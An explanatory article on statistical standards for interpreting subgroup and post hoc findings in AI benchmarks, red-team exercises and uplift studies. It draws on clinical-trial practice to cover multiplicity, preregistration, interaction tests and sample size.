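# Standards for interpreting subgroup and post hoc findings in AI evaluation results

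## What subgroup and post hoc findings are

A subgroup finding in AI evaluation is a result about one part of an evaluation. For example, a language model may answer chemistry questions less well than physics questions, or a safeguard may fail mostly on requests in one language. Evaluators report such findings alongside the overall score because users can learn little from that score about any particular use. Many subgroup findings are also post hoc, meaning that somebody chose the analysis after seeing at least some of the results. Some findings reflect a real property of the system. Others arise by chance from the questions, attacks or people included in the evaluation, and the two kinds look the same in a results table. Medical statisticians faced this problem in drug trials decades ago, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

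What counts as a subgroup depends on the kind of evaluation. A benchmark scores a model's outputs on a fixed set of test items, usually automatically. Its subgroups are sets of items, such as those in Swahili or those marked as hard. In a red-team exercise, human testers or automated agents try to get harmful or forbidden behaviour out of a system. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, and split it by type of attack, or by run when the system attempts the same task many times. An uplift study is a trial that compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. Its subgroups are groups of people, such as novices and experts.

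The definitions of benchmark and red-teaming follow the glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which also notes that people in industry often use "evals" to mean only benchmarks, leaving out studies of people. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also treats automated benchmarks as one type of evaluation that cannot meet every objective. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. An uplift study includes that baseline, so its main result is already a comparison.

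### Level differences and interactions

Suppose model A gets 70% of physics questions and 64% of chemistry questions right, while model B gets 68% and 52%. Model A's six-point drop from physics to chemistry is a level difference, a difference in one system's score between subgroups. Model A's lead over model B is 2 points in physics and 12 points in chemistry. That change in the lead is an interaction, a difference between subgroups in the size of a comparison:

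(64 − 52) − (70 − 68) = 12 − 2 = 10 points.

Level differences and interactions support different claims. Model A's lower chemistry score may mean only that this benchmark's chemistry questions are harder. Model B answered the same questions, so any difficulty that lowers both models' scores by the same number of points cancels out of the interaction. In an uplift study, experts outperforming novices is an expected level difference, while AI access helping experts but not novices is an interaction, which bears on who gains from the system.

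The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) makes the same distinction for drug trials, between factors that are prognostic for a patient's outcome and factors that are predictive of the treatment's effect. Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials*, further divide interactions into quantitative ones, where one treatment is always better but by varying amounts, and qualitative ones, where the better treatment changes from one subgroup to another. Qualitative interactions matter far more to someone choosing between two models, because they change which model to buy. Heterogeneity is the general term for real variation between subgroups, beyond what chance would produce.

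### When the analyst chose the analysis

In their guidelines for the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Wang and colleagues call a subgroup analysis prespecified if the investigators planned and documented it before anyone examined the data. The document must name the outcome, the characteristic that defines the subgroups and the statistical test. AI evaluators run the same benchmark on one model after another, so they only need to put the analysis in writing before anyone sees the results it will use. An evaluator who noticed a weakness in last year's model can therefore prespecify a test for it in this year's model.

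An analysis is post hoc if someone chooses it after the data are available. Such analyses concern Wang and colleagues because readers often cannot tell how many the investigators ran, or whether looking at the data prompted them. In a year from mid-2005, the journal that published their paper ran reports of 59 trials with subgroup analyses, and 40 did not make clear whether any of those analyses had been planned before the data were available.

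A confirmatory analysis tests a prespecified claim, and an exploratory one looks for claims to test later. A post hoc analysis can only be exploratory, but many prespecified analyses are exploratory too, such as a plan to report scores for thirty languages with no prediction about any of them. Similarly, in drug trials, the EMA does not count merely listing a factor for later analysis as prespecifying a particular interest in it.

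### How chance produces subgroup findings

Chance affects benchmark results because the items are a sample. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes them as in effect drawn from a much larger set of possible items. NIST's 2026 statistical report, AI 800-3, uses the same idea to distinguish a model's score on a fixed benchmark from its score on the wider population of similar questions. If a model gets 64% of a benchmark's chemistry items right, that score is a fact about those items. Concluding that the model is weak at chemistry extends the result to questions nobody asked, and a different draw of items would have given a different score. Chance also enters when a model's answers vary from run to run and when participants are selected for an uplift study.

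Chance alone spreads subject scores more widely than most readers expect. If a benchmark has 50 items in each of 20 subjects, and a model's true success rate is 80% in every subject, the standard error of each subject score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. The best and worst scores will typically be about 20 points apart. A table showing 90% for astronomy and 70% for law would therefore be an ordinary result for a model that is equally good at every subject.

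A significance test filters out much of this, but not all. When no real difference exists, a test at the 5% level still gives a significant result 5% of the time. For *k* independent tests of this kind, the chance of no false findings is 0.95^*k*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^*k*.

| Independent tests, no real differences | Chance of at least one false finding | Expected number of false findings |
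|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 14 | 51% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 |

Statisticians call this rise multiplicity. The last row matches a trial of calcium and vitamin D, described by Wang and colleagues, whose investigators planned 60 subgroup analyses and told readers to expect up to three significant results by chance alone. Planning the analyses before the trial did not change this arithmetic. Corrections that demand stronger evidence from each test reduce false positives, but they also miss more real effects.

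Real subgroups are rarely independent. If a benchmark's Swahili items also make up most of its items on East African law, one unlucky batch of questions will affect the results for both subgroups. EMA gives a medical example: kidney function declines with age, so an effect that depends on the kidneys will also appear in the age subgroups. This overlap usually lowers the chance of at least one false finding below the figures in the table, but it also makes false findings occur together and seem to corroborate one another.

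Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers published up to 2024 at leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. About 80% of the papers reported scores for subsets of the task, but only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If both figures are right, more than half of the papers reported subset scores without either. The sample excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, where practice could be better or worse.

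### One test, many possible tests

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that multiplicity is often a problem even for an analyst who ran a single test. They write a test as T(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ stands for every choice in the analysis, including which cases to exclude and which subgroups to compare. An analyst who preregisters fixes φ before seeing *y*. One who fishes for results computes T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken focus on a third case, T(*y*; φ(*y*)), in which the analyst computes one test and reports it honestly, but would have computed a different one if the data had been different.

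"The Garden of Forking Paths" (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. If the effect appeared only among men, the researcher could cite a theory that men are more ideological, and if it appeared only among women, a theory that women are more sensitive to context. Either result would look like a confirmation based on a single test. An AI evaluator who suspects that a model is weaker in languages with little training text is in the same position. If Bengali scores look low, the evaluator tests Bengali, but would have tested Yoruba if its scores had looked low instead. The relevant number of comparisons is therefore the number of tests the evaluator might have run.

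Gelman and Loken argue that a p-value has no clear meaning unless one knows what the analyst would have done with other data, though they concede that it seems unfair to criticise people on that basis. A p-value is how often a result at least this extreme would occur if there were no real effect, and that frequency depends on how the analyst would have handled the other possible datasets. They add that multiplicity matters much less where real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is precise. For example, a good deal of flexibility in the analysis could undermine a 6-point gap over 50 items but not a 40-point gap over thousands.

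The magazine version of the argument, Gelman and Loken's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), adds a case in which researchers tested their own finding. The psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl found a large and significant relation between political extremism and seeing images as black or white instead of shades of grey. Before publishing, they gathered a large new sample and fixed the analysis in advance. They initially estimated that the replication had a 99% chance of reaching significance, but its p-value was 0.59. One failed replication cannot prove that forking paths produced the original result, because an ordinary fluke would look the same, but a plausible theory and a significant test were not enough to ensure that the finding would replicate.

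### The star signs in ISIS-2

The classic demonstration is a trial of heart-attack treatments in 17,187 patients at 417 hospitals, reported in *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988). Half the patients received aspirin for a month and half received a placebo. Within five weeks, 804 of 8,587 patients in the aspirin group had died of vascular causes (9.4%), compared with 1,016 of 8,600 in the placebo group (11.8%). Aspirin reduced the odds of vascular death by 23%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

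The investigators then divided the patients by astrological sign. For those born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin appeared to raise the odds of death by 9% (standard deviation 13). For everyone else, it lowered the odds by 28% (standard deviation 5). The breast cancer trialists' group EBCTCG, in *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, reports 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 with placebo among the Gemini and Libra patients.

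A formal test would not have shown the Gemini and Libra result to be a fluke. The two effects differ by 37 points, or roughly 2.7 standard deviations based on the reported figures, which is well past the usual threshold for significance. Chance alone produces a gap that large in about one comparison in 130. But twelve signs make 66 possible pairs, not counting single signs or groups of three, so a striking pair was likely to turn up. The EBCTCG table includes a second example, from the earlier ISIS-1 trial of the heart drug atenolol. Deaths in the first day or so appeared to fall by 71% among patients born under Leo, against 30% overall. When the analysts counted deaths over the first week, only Scorpio showed a significant benefit.

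Nobody would have withheld aspirin from Libras because of the star-sign result, but the ISIS-2 report also found no apparent benefit in patients with diabetes or a previous heart attack. These discrepancies were about as large as the astrological one, and a doctor could easily have believed either. The ISIS-2 group rejected both because other evidence contradicted them. Another trial had hinted at the opposite for diabetics, and aspirin clearly reduced further heart attacks among patients who had already had one. The group held that, for subgroups like these, the overall result is a better guide to the direction of the effect than the subgroup's own data. An AI evaluator who finds lower scores on Portuguese legal questions is much closer to the diabetes case than to the star signs, since a plausible explanation involving training data is always available.

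### What an average can hide

Evaluators should still report subgroup results alongside the overall score, because the overall score can hide a serious failure in a small subgroup. Suppose a red-team exercise includes 960 attacks in English and 40 in Zulu, and 12 of the English attacks and 20 of the Zulu ones succeed. The overall attack success rate is 3.2%, which sounds tolerable, but the safeguard fails against half of the Zulu attacks. The overall rate is accurate, but it mostly reflects performance in English because 96% of the attacks were in English.

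The EMA treats missed differences as no less important than false ones. In its guideline, it notes that people often cite the risk of false positives as a reason to dismiss a subgroup result, and it does not accept the assumption that effects are consistent across important subgroups without further investigation. The absence of a significant interaction is weak evidence that effects are consistent, because most trials are too small to detect one, as Wang and colleagues also point out. This problem is worst in small subgroups, where a real failure can easily go unnoticed.

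This emphasis differs from the ISIS-2 group's, and much of the difference comes from what each side can assume beforehand. The heart-attack investigators had biological grounds for expecting aspirin to work in the same direction in nearly all their patients, so the overall result deserved the most weight. Evaluators of language models have weaker grounds for such an assumption. Developers train models on far more text in some languages than in others, and a safeguard tuned on English requests may well fail in other languages. In a safety evaluation, missing a failure is also worse than raising a false alarm, because a false alarm usually leads only to some extra testing, while anyone who finds a missed failure can exploit it. These are both reasons to look at subgroups and to treat a surprising result as a lead, whose credibility then depends on whether there was prior reason to expect it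 and whether it appears again in other data.

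## Choosing subgroups and analyses before the results are seen

The surest way for evaluators to show that they had a reason to expect a difference is to write the reason down before any results exist. A written plan also limits the number of comparisons and makes evaluators check whether their subgroups are large enough to reveal a difference while they can still collect more data.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much results can vary when researchers don't fix their choices in advance. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull a later estimate towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models with five questions, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. People typically score between 0.3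 and 0.6 on the anchoring index, and a score below zero means that the anchor pushed estimates away. The versions ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher reporting a single version could have concluded that models show strong anchoring, none at all or the reverse. Choosing the model and the question after seeing such results is in effect choosing a subgroup.

### What the plan contains

The plan opens with one main question and the one outcome that will answer it. An evaluator with three outcomes and ten subgroups has thirty comparisons to choose from, so choosing the outcome matters as much as choosing the subgroups.

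Evaluators next make a short list of subgroups, with a reason and an expected direction for each. A good reason rests on something they already know, such as the make-up of the training data or a weakness in last year's model. The direction matters because a theory is usually available to explain a difference either way, as in Gelman and Loken's example of the mathematics test. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, names race, gender and age as the groups to compare in its worked example of choosing between two face recognition systems. Such a list fixes which groups evaluators will compare, but for a confirmatory claim they also need to state what they expect to find.

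The plan then names the test and the correction for multiplicity. In the Holm–Bonferroni method, a common correction, the evaluator ranks the *k* p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first that misses its threshold. The smallest p-value must be below 0.017 with three subgroups and below 0.0017 with thirty, so adding speculative subgroups makes effects in the more plausible ones harder to confirm.

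Evaluators also need to state the smallest difference that would matter. Otherwise they may present a trivial but statistically significant difference as important, and they cannot say what a non-significant result has ruled out. Finally, they need to label each planned result as confirmatory or exploratory and, for confirmatory results, write in advance the wording they will use for each possible outcome.

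Researchers using Vaccaro's template also specify the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the sampling settings and a rule for refused or malformed answers. They report how many prompts and models they tried during development, because they could otherwise cheat by exploring widely and then registering only the analysis that worked. They can still lie about this, though a dated record makes lying riskier. A plan can also include branches. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit to using harder items if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

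Carro and colleagues place registration at the end of the third of six phases, before data collection. They allow evaluators to register privately, for example with a review board, which suits safety work where a public list of suspected weak points could help attackers. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly includes questions on whether a verifiable, time-stamped plan came before the evaluation and how the report will break down results. The checklist described in the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers the choice of baseline, the type of analysis and a pilot study. Researchers can even register a protocol for models that do not yet exist, as in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026).

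### A plan for a multilingual safety benchmark

Suppose a developer has replaced a model's safeguard, and evaluators want to know whether the new one works as well outside plain English. Their plan could read as follows.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main question | Does the new safeguard lower the share of harmful requests that the model answers, compared with the old one? |
| Data | 1,200 harmful requests. Evaluators assign 300 at random to each of four forms, translate them, and send every request to the model under both safeguards. |
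| Reference group | Plain English |
| Subgroup 1 | Swahili. Reason: the safeguard's training data includes little Swahili. Expected: a smaller fall than in English. |
| Subgroup 2 | Arabic in Latin letters. Reason: the training data has Arabic script only. Expected: a smaller fall. |
| Subgroup 3 | Hindi and English mixed. Reason: the training data has one language per request. Expected: a smaller fall. |
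| Test | Compare the fall in each subgroup with the fall in English (an interaction), two-sided |
| Correction | Holm–Bonferroni across the three tests, at 5% overall |
| Smallest difference that matters | A fall 10 percentage points smaller than in English |
| Unusable answers | Empty answers count as refusals. Two reviewers, unaware of which safeguard was on, judge garbled ones. |
| Labels for the three tests | "Confirmed" if the test passes in the expected direction. Otherwise "ruled out" if the 95% interval excludes a 10-point shortfall, and "unresolved" if it does not. |
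| Everything else | "Exploratory", including results by type of harm |

The calculation behind the figure of 300 requests assumes that the two safeguards give different results on 14% of requests, and that the new one lowers the rate of harmful answers by 10 percentage points in English but not at all in Swahili. The change on each request, scored −1, 0 or 1, then has a variance of 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13 in English and 0.14 in Swahili. The standard error of the interaction is √(0.13/300 + 0.14/300) = 0.03, or 3 points, so a true 10-point shortfall is 3.3 standard errors from zero. The strictest step of the correction requires an estimate at least 2.4 standard errors from zero, which gives the evaluators about an 83% chance of confirming the shortfall. Their chance of confirming a 5-point shortfall is only about one in four, which is why the plan includes the label "unresolved".

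### How much data subgroups need

Subgroup comparisons need far more data than overall ones. In the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), Andrew Gelman derives how much more for a trial with *N* participants. Half of them get the treatment, such as access to an AI system, and the participants divide equally into two subgroups, a and b. The standard deviation of the outcome within each group is σ.

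The overall effect is the difference between two averages, each based on *N*/2 people. The variance of an average is σ² divided by the number of people, and the variances of independent averages add up, so

SE(overall) = √(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*.

The interaction is the effect in subgroup a minus the effect in subgroup b. It involves four averages, each based on *N*/4 people:

SE(interaction) = √(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*.

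The standard error has doubled. Subtracting two of the four averages adds as much uncertainty as adding them would. The same doubling occurs on a benchmark when two models answer the same *N* items. The standard error of one model's lead is σ/√*N*, where σ is now the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. The difference between its leads on two halves of the benchmark has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*.

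The chance of detecting an effect depends on its size divided by its standard error. For an 80% chance at the 5% level, that ratio must be about 2.8: 1.96 to reach significance and another 0.84 so that four studies in five get there. Setting the ratio to 2.8 and solving for *N* gives

*N*(overall) = (2.8 × 2σ / effect)²
*N*(interaction) = (2.8 × 4σ / interaction)².

Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect requires 4 times the sample needed to detect the overall effect. If the interaction is half as large, it requires 16 times the sample. For example, in an uplift study with a pass-or-fail outcome and a success rate near 50%, the standard deviation is about 0.5. Detecting an overall gain of 20 percentage points then takes 196 people. Detecting a 20-point difference in gain between novices and experts takes 784, and detecting a 10-point difference takes 3,136.

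Few studies are that large. A study with an 80% chance of detecting its overall effect has about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. Gelman points out that the interactions that are detected are also misleading, because when the true effect is that small relative to the standard error, an estimate reaches significance only if chance inflates it. In his simulation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true value.

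The figure of sixteen depends on the assumption that interactions are half as large as overall effects, which Gelman calls a reasonable default for psychology and medicine. If a treatment produces a gain of 40 points in one subgroup and nothing in the other, the overall effect is 20 and the interaction is 40, and detecting either takes the same sample size. A safeguard that works in English and fails completely in Swahili fits this pattern. Evaluators can therefore hope to catch a total failure with an ordinary sample, but they will often miss a partial weakness.

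Unequal subgroups require more data. If one subgroup makes up a share *p* of the participants, the factor of 4 becomes 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). If experts are a tenth of the sample, detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect takes about 11 times the data instead of 4 times.

### A stricter threshold for new claims

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Kelly and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for planning trials of AI assistance. Under its 33 guidelines, researchers would choose subgroups in advance on theoretical grounds, for example by baseline skill, and state the expected direction and size of each effect. They would test subgroup differences with interaction terms rather than separate tests in each subgroup. If the sample was too small for a subgroup analysis, they would have to say so in the report. Kelly and colleagues estimate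 that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed for an overall effect, but that is enough only if the interaction is as large as the overall effect.

Some researchers use a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for novel causal claims. They argue that early studies set precedents in a young field, and that the many choices open to researchers can produce false positives. They accept looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

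The stricter threshold makes a real effect harder to detect with the same amount of data. At 0.005, an estimate must be at least 2.81 standard errors from zero. In a study designed to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the expected estimate is 2.80 standard errors from zero, so the chance of meeting the stricter threshold is only about 50%. Getting back to 80% requires an expected estimate 3.65 standard errors from zero, which takes (3.65/2.80)², or about 1.7, times as much data.

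| True effect, in a study sized for the overall effect | Chance of detection at 0.05 | Chance of detection at 0.005 | Data for 80% at 0.05 | Data for 80% at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | 80% | 50% | 1× | 1.7× |
| Interaction of the same size | 29% | 8% | 4× | 6.8× |
| Interaction half as large | 10% | 2% | 16× | 27× |

The benefit of the stricter threshold depends on how many of the researchers' ideas are true. Suppose they test 100 new claims about overall effects, of which 10 are true, in studies of this size. At 0.05 they would expect 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones, so 36% of their findings would be false. At 0.005 they would expect 5 true findings and about 0.5 false ones, or 8% false. The stricter threshold suits a headline claim that an AI system makes novices more capable, because other people will build on that claim, but it is a poor choice for a possible safeguard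 failure, where each of the three extra misses could leave a vulnerability unfixed. Kelly and colleagues soften the threshold by asking for exact p-values and graded wording such as "suggestive", so that a result at 0.02 still appears in the report. Evaluators can go further by retesting any result below 0.05 after correction and treating only those below 0.005 as established.

Evaluators should also state whether the 0.005 threshold applies to each subgroup or to the whole set. Ten independent tests at 0.005 have about a 5% chance of producing any false finding, so applying the threshold to each test already limits false findings about as much as an ordinary correction at 0.05. Adding Holm–Bonferroni would lower the threshold for the smallest p-value to 0.0005, which few subgroup samples could meet.

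None of this is settled practice. Kelly and colleagues write that their framework has had no systematic community review or pilot, and that nobody has tested whether following it improves research. They also exclude pure benchmark evaluations from its scope. The case for interaction tests and prespecified subgroups rests on the arithmetic and on decades of drug trials, not on their framework. The 0.005 threshold is a judgement about tradeoffs, and evaluators who weigh them differently can reasonably choose another.

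### Dividing the test items

Evaluators usually adjust prompts and settings until a model performs properly, and those adjustments can end up fitted to the particular items they used. To prevent this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, written by a group of government AI institutes, recommends splitting the items into three sets with no overlap:

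- an exploratory set of about 2–5 items, which evaluators read closely to see how the model behaves;
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, on which they try out prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set of the remaining 20–30%, which they do not look at during tuning and use only for the final result.

The split protects subgroup findings too. If a model looks weak in one language during tuning, researchers can put that in the plan as a prediction and test it fairly on the evaluation set. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, followed a similar sequence. After the last development run, the researchers wrote down a direction, a range and fallback wording for each headline claim, and then scored the test set once. Nine of the thirteen outcomes were exactly as specified. Without the written ranges, the researchers could easily have reworded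 the other four as successes.

The drawback is that this requires a larger evaluation set. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so keeping 20–30% of the items makes every subgroup's standard error about 1.8 to 2.2 times as large. If a subject has 50 items, 10 to 15 remain, and for a model with a true success rate of 80%, the standard error of that subject's score rises from 5.7 points to between 10 and 13. If the safeguard evaluators had only 1,200 requests in total, they would have 60 to 90 left in each form, and their chance of confirming a 10-point shortfall in Swahili would fall from 83% to below 30%. To keep 300 per form, they would need between 4,000 and 6,000 requests.

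The network's footnote describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. If 200 items are enough to settle the prompts, a benchmark of 4,000 can keep 3,800 for evaluation. Evaluators who fix their prompts in advance and tune nothing don't need a tuning set. Those who do split the items should split them within each subgroup, because a random split of the whole benchmark can leave a language with few items almost absent from the evaluation set. The document covers automated capability tests and not safeguard testing, but the reasons for the split apply to both.

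### When evaluators depart from the plan

Evaluators rarely follow their plans exactly, and they differ on how deviations should affect their claims. Carro and colleagues consider deviations completely acceptable if evaluators explain them clearly. The preregistration for the fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of studies on a specialised language model, set a much stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". A deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study.

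*IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, shows why an explanation alone may not be enough. Its plan excluded empty answers from the first test, but the researchers instead gave empty answers from one model, GPT-5.2, an omission score of 4. Under the registered rule, five of the six models pass the test and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08), so the treatment of empty answers decided the finding for that model. Readers can see this because the paper describes both analyses and gives their results.

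That practice is better than cancelling every claim over any deviation, which gives evaluators a reason not to record small deviations, or accepting every explained deviation, which leaves readers to guess whether it changed the answer. The claim can keep its confirmatory label if both analyses agree, but should become exploratory if they disagree. The same applies to a step in *PREP-Eval* that lets evaluators revise their analysis after a first look at the data. Documenting the revision is honest, but the revised analysis is still post hoc.

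### Failures that nobody foresaw

A plan records which analyses were chosen before the results were seen, and evaluators may still look at and report anything else. Vaccaro, like Carro and colleagues, gives this reply to the common objection that the failures that matter most are the ones no evaluator would have thought to list. Vaccaro acknowledges that some of the field's most important findings came from unplanned exploration. If the safeguard evaluators notice, for example, that the model answers far more requests about poisons than about weapons, they can report it on the front page of their results, labelled "exploratory", and then test it properly.

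Readers who know that a team labels its unexpected findings as unexpected also have more reason to believe the team when it later confirms one.

The objection is stronger when it concerns time and money. Writing a plan takes work at the start, and 300 requests used on each of three predicted weak spots can't be used for a broad search. Carro and colleagues concede that their protocol does not suit purely exploratory work or evaluations with very short deadlines. An evaluator with two days before a model's release may do better to search widely and report all the findings as exploratory. With more time, the plan can reserve part of the budget for open-ended search.

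Managers may also take "exploratory" to mean that a finding can be ignored. The plan can guard against this by linking the label to an action. For example, it could require a retest within a week of any apparent failure on dangerous requests, whether or not anyone predicted the failure.

Vaccaro also cites an objection from the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration has much value when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap experiments make it easier to search until something works, and that the search leaves no trace in the published paper. But low costs weaken the objection about unforeseen failures, because an evaluator who missed something in the first plan can often afford to write a second.

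## Testing whether subgroups differ and by how much

The most common mistake is to test each subgroup separately and conclude that the subgroups differ because one result is significant and the other is not. Suppose model A leads model B by 12 points on a benchmark's physics questions and by 5 points on its chemistry questions, and each lead has a standard error of 5 points. The physics lead is 2.4 standard errors from zero (p = 0.016), and the chemistry lead is 1 standard error from zero (p = 0.32). An evaluator could easily report that model A is better at physics but not at chemistry, but that claim is about an interaction (whether the two leads differ), which neither test examined.

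### Comparing two subgroups directly

The right test uses the difference between the two leads. Altman and Bland (2003), in *Interaction revisited*, a short note for medical researchers, give the formula for two independent estimates, E₁ and E₂:

d = E₁ − E₂
SE(d) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)
z = d / SE(d)

Here d is 12 − 5 = 7 points and its standard error is √(25 + 25) = 7.07, so z = 0.99 and p = 0.32. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 21 points. Model A's lead could be the same in both subjects or 20 points larger in physics, so the evaluator can't yet claim either.

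Altman and Bland give an example from trials of hormone replacement therapy. The treatment reduced the risk of fracture by 33% in younger women (significant) and by 12% in older women (not significant), but a test of the difference between the two reductions gave p = 0.2. They take logarithms of the relative risks before subtracting because the logarithms are closer to normally distributed. AI evaluators need to do the same when they compare ratios, such as how many times more often an attack succeeds without a safeguard.

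Trained researchers often compare two effects by testing each one separately, when they should test the difference between them. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 papers in five leading journals and found that 79 made this error and 78 tested the difference.

The mistake is easy to make because p-values can look very different when the estimates behind them are not very different. As Andrew Gelman's blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) explains, a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would ignore, corresponds to an estimate 1.28 standard errors from zero. A p-value of 0.005, which most would call strong evidence, corresponds to an estimate 2.81 standard errors from zero. If two identical experiments gave these results, a test of the difference between them would give z = 1.53/√2 = 1.08 and p = 0.28.

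*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) argues that a language-model study by Arnett and Bergen made a related mistake. Arnett and Bergen had reported that models do worse in agglutinative languages, which string together many separable word parts, than in fusional ones, where a single ending carries several meanings. When a t-test on the Goldfish models found no significant gap, they concluded that those models had none. But a real gap can easily give a non-significant result, and they did not report the same t-test for the "before" case, so readers could not tell whether the gap had shrunk.

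Comparing confidence intervals by eye leads to a milder error. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the estimates differ significantly, but they can also differ significantly when the intervals overlap. If both standard errors are 5, the intervals stop overlapping once the estimates are 19.6 points apart, but the proper test finds a significant difference at only 13.9 points. An evaluator who relies on overlap would miss every difference in between.

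The formula also assumes large samples. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, found that the system wrongly flagged harmless items more often when their language was unclear than when they were in English, by 8 percentage points. The reported rates work out to 2 of 12 items against 4 of 46. For counts this small, Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of each possible table of counts, is better, and it gave p = 0.59. One fewer error among the 12 would have erased the gap. The audit's power calculation shows that the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 36 to 41 points or more, which keeps readers from mistaking the non-significant result for evidence that the system treats the groups equally.

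### More than two subgroups

Suppose the benchmark has four subjects, and model A's leads are 12 points in physics, 5 in chemistry, 3 in biology and −2 in law, each with a standard error of 5. The difference between physics and law is nominally significant (z = 14/7.07 = 1.98, p = 0.048), but this p-value doesn't account for the evaluator picking the most extreme of the six possible pairs after seeing the leads.

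A heterogeneity test avoids this by using all the subgroups at once. It measures how far each estimate Eᵢ lies from their average Ē, in which each estimate has a weight of 1/SEᵢ²:

Q = Σ (Eᵢ − Ē)² / SEᵢ²

The average lead is 4.5 points, so Q = (7.5² + 0.5² + 1.5² + 6.5²)/25 = 4.04. If the true lead were the same in all *k* subjects, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean here is 3. A value of 4.04 or more would then occur about 26% of the time, so the leads vary only a little more than expected by chance. With only two subgroups, Q equals z² and the two tests agree.

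Cochrane, which produces many of medicine's systematic reviews, requires its reviewers to run this kind of test when they compare subgroups. Its handbook explains that the test often misses real heterogeneity when groups are few or small, which is why some reviewers use a significance threshold of 0.10 instead of 0.05. The handbook also notes that with many large groups, the test can detect differences too small to matter.

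Evaluators therefore also need to estimate how much the true leads vary. The four observed leads have a variance of 101/3 = 33.7. Chance accounts for 5² = 25 of that, leaving 8.7, so the estimated standard deviation of the true leads, usually written τ, is about 3 points. Reviewers often report the same information as I², the percentage of the variation not due to chance, which is 8.7/33.7, or 26%. Cochrane's rough guide treats values up to 40% as possibly unimportant. τ is more useful to most readers of an evaluation because it is in points, so they can compare it with the smallest difference that matters. Both estimates are very uncertain with only four subgroups.

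### Shared items and related items

The formula for SE(d) works only if the two estimates are independent. Altman and Bland warn against comparing a subset with the whole group that contains it, which is what evaluators do when they write that a model is worse in Swahili than overall. Evaluators should compare Swahili with the other languages. If a benchmark contains the same questions in several languages, even those estimates are not independent, so evaluators should calculate the difference between languages for each question and then average those differences.

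Two models that answer the same questions also give related results, because some questions are hard for both. The variance of the difference between their scores on a question is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ is the correlation between their scores. Suppose two models each get about 70% of 200 questions right. Ignoring the pairing gives the difference a standard error of 4.6 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the correct figure is 3.2 points, the same gain in precision as doubling the number of questions. To use it, evaluators need each model's result on every question, which many developers don't publish.

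Related questions make a test score less certain. If a reading test has 40 passages with five questions each, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong, so the 200 questions provide less information than 200 unrelated ones. With *m* questions per passage and a correlation of *r* between questions on the same passage, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. If *r* is 0.5, that factor is 3, and the test is about as precise as one with 67 independent questions. When two models are compared, *r* is the correlation between their score differences on questions about the same passage, which is often smaller.

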